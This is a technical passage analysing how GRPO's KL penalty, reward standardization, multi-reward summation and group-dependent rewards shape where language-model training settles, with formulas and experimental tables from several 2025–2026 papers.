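Where training ends up can depend on how far the policy moves in each round. If the reference model succeeds 1% of the time and $\beta$ is 1, the first full round raises the success rate to 99.6%, past the tipping point, and later rounds raise it to 100%. With small gradient steps from the same start, the success rate would stop rising at about 15%.

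Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with $\beta = 0.1$. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, and it hardly changed on questions that the model had never answered correctly, as the formula predicts. But at this value of $\beta$, the formula gives a limit above 99.99% for any question that starts at 1% or higher. The success rate therefore moved in the predicted direction, but the run doesn't show that training reaches the predicted limit.

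GRPO's usual penalty differs from the KL divergence in these equations. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it as an estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and its average value is correct. But Vojnovic and Yun show that, for on-policy samples, its gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, with the two policies swapped. This version heavily penalizes a policy for making any of the reference model's behavior very rare, including its mistakes. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $(p - p_{\text{ref}})/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. The table gives the success rates at which training settles when it starts from a reference model with a 10% success rate and uses small steps and large groups.

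| $\beta$ | Standard KL, plain rewards | Standard KL, standardized | GRPO's penalty, plain rewards | GRPO's penalty, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | over 99.9% | 100% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 100% | 58.5% | 83.8% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 45.3% | 31.6% | 59.2% |

At $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the standard penalty barely affects a question like this one. With GRPO's penalty, the error rate is 3.6% with plain rewards and about 0.1% with standardized rewards. In groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation only doubles the step, so training with standardized rewards ends at the same points as training with plain rewards in a large group.

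If the trainer instead subtracts the standard penalty from the reward before standardizing, the shared divisor cancels from the equation and the end point in the first example returns from 0.45 to 0.23. Training may not settle there smoothly, because all responses have the same penalized reward at that optimum. As the policy approaches it, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, and dividing by it keeps the advantages large.

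In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also argue against standardizing the penalty, because this changes GRPO's implied objective. They compute the advantage from the checker's reward alone, then subtract a separate KL term for each token. This term includes the penalties on all later tokens, which GRPO's penalty leaves out even though earlier tokens affect later ones. In their main experiment with a large model, the method improved pass@16 on mathematics and kept the policy closer to the reference model than the usual penalties did.

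### Forecasting chance events

The conflict from the 70/30 example can arise within a single prompt when the outcome is random. Suppose a model must state the probability of an event that happens 70% of the time. Its reward is minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward is highest when the model says 70%.

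The training data usually contain one outcome per prompt, so every forecast in a group is scored against the same outcome. If the forecasts $x_i$ lie close to their mean $m$, with standard deviation $s$, their advantages are approximately as follows.

| Outcome | How often | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | $2(1-m)(x_i - m)$ | $(x_i - m)/s$ |
| Event does not happen | 30% | $-2m(x_i - m)$ | $-(x_i - m)/s$ |

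Without the division, the average advantage is $2(0.7 - m)(x_i - m)$. This favours higher forecasts when the mean is below 70% and lower ones when it is above 70%, so the forecasts settle at the true probability. At $m = 0.9$, for example, a miss pushes the forecasts down nine times as strongly as a hit pushes them up.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two pushes equally strong, so only their direction and frequency matter. The average advantage becomes $0.4(x_i - m)/s$, whatever the mean forecast is. Higher forecasts therefore always have a higher average advantage, and the model drifts towards forecasting 100%. For any event with a probability below one half, it drifts towards 0%.

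The same cancellation happens with any smooth score that rewards higher forecasts when the event happens and lower ones when it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found the effect when training with the log-likelihood of the outcome as the score. They also calculated GRPO's advantages for squared error and found the same pattern, but did not train a model with that score. Their calculations show little bias while forecasts are spread evenly from 1% to 99%. The bias appears once the policy begins to concentrate, and it grows as forecasts become more extreme.

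The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a "yes". A minimal model learned which of 99 probabilities to state for each category. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene expression in cells, with real laboratory results as outcomes. The table shows the calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

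| Method | Artificial questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

On the artificial questions, GRPO ended up predicting 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above it. This fits the size of its error. When true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the more likely outcome happens 75% of the time on average, which is 24 points below the predicted 99%.

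Accuracy, which counts only whether a forecast falls on the right side of 50%, would not have revealed the problem, because all four methods scored 75% on the artificial questions and 67% or 68% on the gene experiments. Clipping did not change the result, even with a limit tight enough to remove many samples.

The problem comes from using a separate divisor for each outcome. A divisor computed over a large batch would be nearly the same whether or not a particular event happened, so it should preserve the balance at 70%. Bereket and Leskovec did not test this.

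### Several rewards added together

Developers often reward a response for several things at once, such as a correct answer, a valid format and a limited length. The simplest approach is to add the rewards and standardize the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this can give different outcomes the same advantages. With two responses and two right-or-wrong rewards, standardizing gives the same pair of advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though in the second case one response is better on both rewards.

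GDPO standardizes each reward within the group before adding them:

$$\hat A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{R_{k,i} - \bar R_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $k$ numbers the rewards and $w_k$ is the weight of each. It then standardizes the sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. The advantages for totals of 0 and 2 are now twice as large as those for 0 and 1.

Removing the division from GRPO also distinguishes these two cases. Liu and colleagues compared the three rules on tool calling, where the model must choose functions and fill in their arguments. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five training runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

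| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without the division, the model learned to call tools about as accurately as with GRPO but never used the required format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A more specific cause may be the difference in reward scales. When all responses in a group are equally correct, their rewards can differ by only one point, for format. In other groups, rewards can differ by six points for correctness. The division gives both kinds of group similar weight, and without it correctness dominates the batch. Magnifying small reward differences can amplify noise, but here it seems to have made the format learnable.

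GDPO removes the relative scale of the rewards even within a group, which can change the policy training settles on. Suppose the model must choose between one response that earns 3 points for correctness and none for format, and another that earns 1 point for format and none for correctness. If the rewards are added before normalization, training favors the first response, whether or not the advantages are divided by the standard deviation. GDPO standardizes each reward separately, so with equal weights the two standardized rewards cancel and training favors neither response. To make correctness count three times as much, a designer has to set the weights $w_k$ accordingly.

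The same cancellation undermines an example in *GDPO*. Three responses score 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second, so their totals are equal. According to the paper, GDPO gives them nonzero advantages, but the second reward is one minus the first, so the normalized rewards cancel and GDPO's advantages are also zero. GDPO can give different advantages to responses with equal totals if there are three rewards or unequal weights.

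Weights may still fail to control which reward a model prioritizes when one is much easier to earn. On mathematics problems with a target length of 4,000 tokens, models trained with either method first learned to write short responses and lost accuracy. Lowering the weight of the length reward to one half barely changed how often responses exceeded the target. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of responses over the target length also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

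*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the summed reward, which preserves the rewards' relative scale, but changes the divisor. GRPO divides by the square root of the sum of all variances and covariances among the rewards, so a reward on a large scale dominates the divisor. CorrGRPO replaces these with correlations. Its divisor is the square root of the number of rewards if they are uncorrelated, and the number of rewards if they are all perfectly positively correlated.

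With a single reward, the correlation matrix contains only a 1, so CorrGRPO does not rescale the advantages. This makes it closer to the undivided rule than its name suggests. It has a weakness when two rewards are exact opposites, as in the choice between correctness and format, because the correlations then sum to zero and only a small constant prevents division by zero.

Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a coding model with seven rewards. CorrGRPO had the highest average accuracy over four benchmarks at every size. With the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, it averaged 51.5%, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. The main coding experiments did not include the undivided rule, so we can't tell from them whether the correlations helped or leaving out the variances was enough.

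Standardizing each reward separately matters most when the rewards' scales are unrelated. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without known answers, using two rewards computed from the model's own outputs. One reward measured how many other responses reached the same answer, and the other measured how confident the model was in each token. When they added the rewards before standardizing, confidence dominated the gradient by about a factor of ten. Standardizing each reward first removed this imbalance, but the policy still degenerated after about 240 steps. Training remained stable through the final step, 340, only when they also penalized large changes to the 2% of tokens that most reduced the policy's randomness.

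### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Subtracting the group mean was harmless in all the cases so far, but it is not when a response's reward depends on the other responses, as it does when a developer rewards a group for variety. Each response then affects the others' rewards, so the mean of those rewards is no longer a valid baseline.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what the update then does. A response affects the group's total reward in two ways, through its own reward and through its effect on the rewards of the others. The true gradient of the total counts both with a weight of 1. In the average GRPO update, the effect on the others has a weight of

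$$\alpha = -\frac{1}{G-1}.$$

The sign is negative because raising the others' rewards also raises the baseline. GRPO therefore trains the policy to make each response score higher than the rest of its group, including by lowering their rewards. Plain REINFORCE with a baseline that does not depend on the group does not account for a response's effect on the others' rewards, so $\alpha = 0$.

In a group of two responses, a bonus for differing from each other goes equally to both, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. More generally, in a group of $G$ responses, GRPO keeps a fraction $\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$ of any bonus based on symmetric comparisons between pairs. This fraction is zero for groups of two, one third for groups of four and three sevenths for groups of eight, and it stays below one half for any group size.

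The consequences are clearest when a model should match a target distribution, for example by giving answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Gao and colleagues consider a reward of twice the answer's target probability minus the fraction of the other responses that gave the same answer. At the end point, both answers must have the same value to the update, which gives a probability for A of

$$x = \frac12 + \frac{0.4}{1+\alpha},$$

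or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

| Update rule | Final probability of answer A |
|---|---|
| True gradient | 70% |
| REINFORCE | 90% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 96.7% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 100% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% |

Larger groups move GRPO's end point towards REINFORCE's, which is still not the target. REINFORCE overshoots because each response's reward includes its own penalty for repeating an answer but not the equal penalty it causes for the other responses.

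Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which gives each response credit for its effect on the whole group. It computes the group's total reward with and without the response:

$$\hat A_i = R(\text{group}) - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\text{group without } i).$$

The second term does not depend on response $i$, so it is a valid baseline, and the average update follows the true gradient. For rewards based on comparing pairs of responses, the method needs no extra model calls. In groups of two, removing response $i$ leaves one response with nothing to compare it to, so the method replaces the second term with an estimate from the rest of the batch.

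To test the predicted end points, they trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer multiple-choice prompts with a single letter, so that they could read its exact probabilities. In all 12 runs with a predicted end point, the final probabilities differed from it by at most 0.018, summed over the four options. They then trained the model on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions for which the target is the distribution of answers in a given country. The table shows the squared error on new questions, which was 0.197 before training.

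| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model much worse at representing opinion than it was before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the trained model's samples gave the same answer. REINFORCE reached an error of 0.131, which is between the errors of the other two methods, as the theory predicts.

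For open-ended prompts, Gao and colleagues multiplied each response's quality score by a bonus for its distance from the others. With groups of two, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers among ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. GRPO's individual responses scored higher for quality (9.04 versus 8.51), so someone who read only one response per prompt would have preferred the GRPO model despite its narrower range of answers. Increasing the weight of the diversity bonus made that range collapse faster under GRPO, because two responses are equally far from each other and the bonus only magnifies their difference in quality.

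A larger bonus can correct GRPO in some other cases. For a symmetric bonus based on pairs, multiplying it by 3 in groups of four, or by $7/3$ in groups of eight, gives the right average update. No multiplier works in groups of two, or in groups of any size when the bonus also depends on quality.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes where training ends, and the change depends irregularly on group size. In one test with a diversity bonus, the true optimum puts 54% of the probability on the best option. GRPO without the division should end at 87.5% in groups of four and 79% in groups of eight. With the division, the trained models ended at 69.5% and 71.7%, closer to the optimum in both cases. On GlobalOpinionQA, however, the division increased GRPO's error from 0.491 to 0.508 in groups of two and from 0.181 to 0.207 in groups of four.
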